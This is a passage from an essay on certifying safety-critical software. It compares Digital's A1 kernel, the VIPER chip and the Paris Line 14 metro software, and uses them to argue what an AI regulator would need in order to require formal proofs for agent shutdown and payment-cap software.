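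Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have been working since 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for aircraft products that use machine learning. At the start of 2026, the standard was still a draft and EASA's specifications were a proposal. By then, an industry with decades of experience in certifying software had spent more than six years on rules for fixed, narrow networks and had left highly autonomous systems for later.

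### Why Paris succeeded and A1 did not

Size is part of the explanation. A data diode can reach EAL7, while no commercial general-purpose operating system for ordinary computers has come close. But size can't be the whole explanation, because line 14's software was larger than Digital's kernel.

| | Digital's kernel | VIPER | Line 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Almost 50,000 statements | One simple chip | 86,000 lines of code |
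| Did the requirements stay the same? | No, customers moved to workstations and networks | Largely | Yes, the track and trains were known |
| Who could judge the proof? | Government evaluators, who were not the buyers | Outside specialists, after sales had begun | The buyer's own engineers |
| Result | Cancelled | Lawsuit and few sales | In service since 1998 |

A railway's basic safety requirement hardly changes in 30 years, so keeping one version of the software for nearly nine years was not a problem. Digital's customers, however, wanted something different by the time the kernel was ready. Requirements for the software that stops an AI agent or caps its payments seem more likely to stay stable, as the railway's did, provided that the authority keeps the specification short and resists adding to it. Requirements for a chatbot's behaviour seem more likely to change during development, as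 they did in the computer market of the 1980s.

The buyer may matter even more. RATP wanted the proof, could judge it and had to run the trains. In the United States, the evaluators understood the proofs, but procurement officers bought the machines and could waive the proof requirement when a cheaper machine became available. Charter and Teknis relied on a proof they seem to have been unable to assess themselves.

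Most companies that buy an AI system will be in Charter's position, so somebody else would have to do what RATP's engineers did. An authority that required proofs would need its own specialists and the power to keep unproven systems off the market. It would have to hire the specialists before the first application arrived, since RATP had been working with formal methods for about a decade when line 14 opened.
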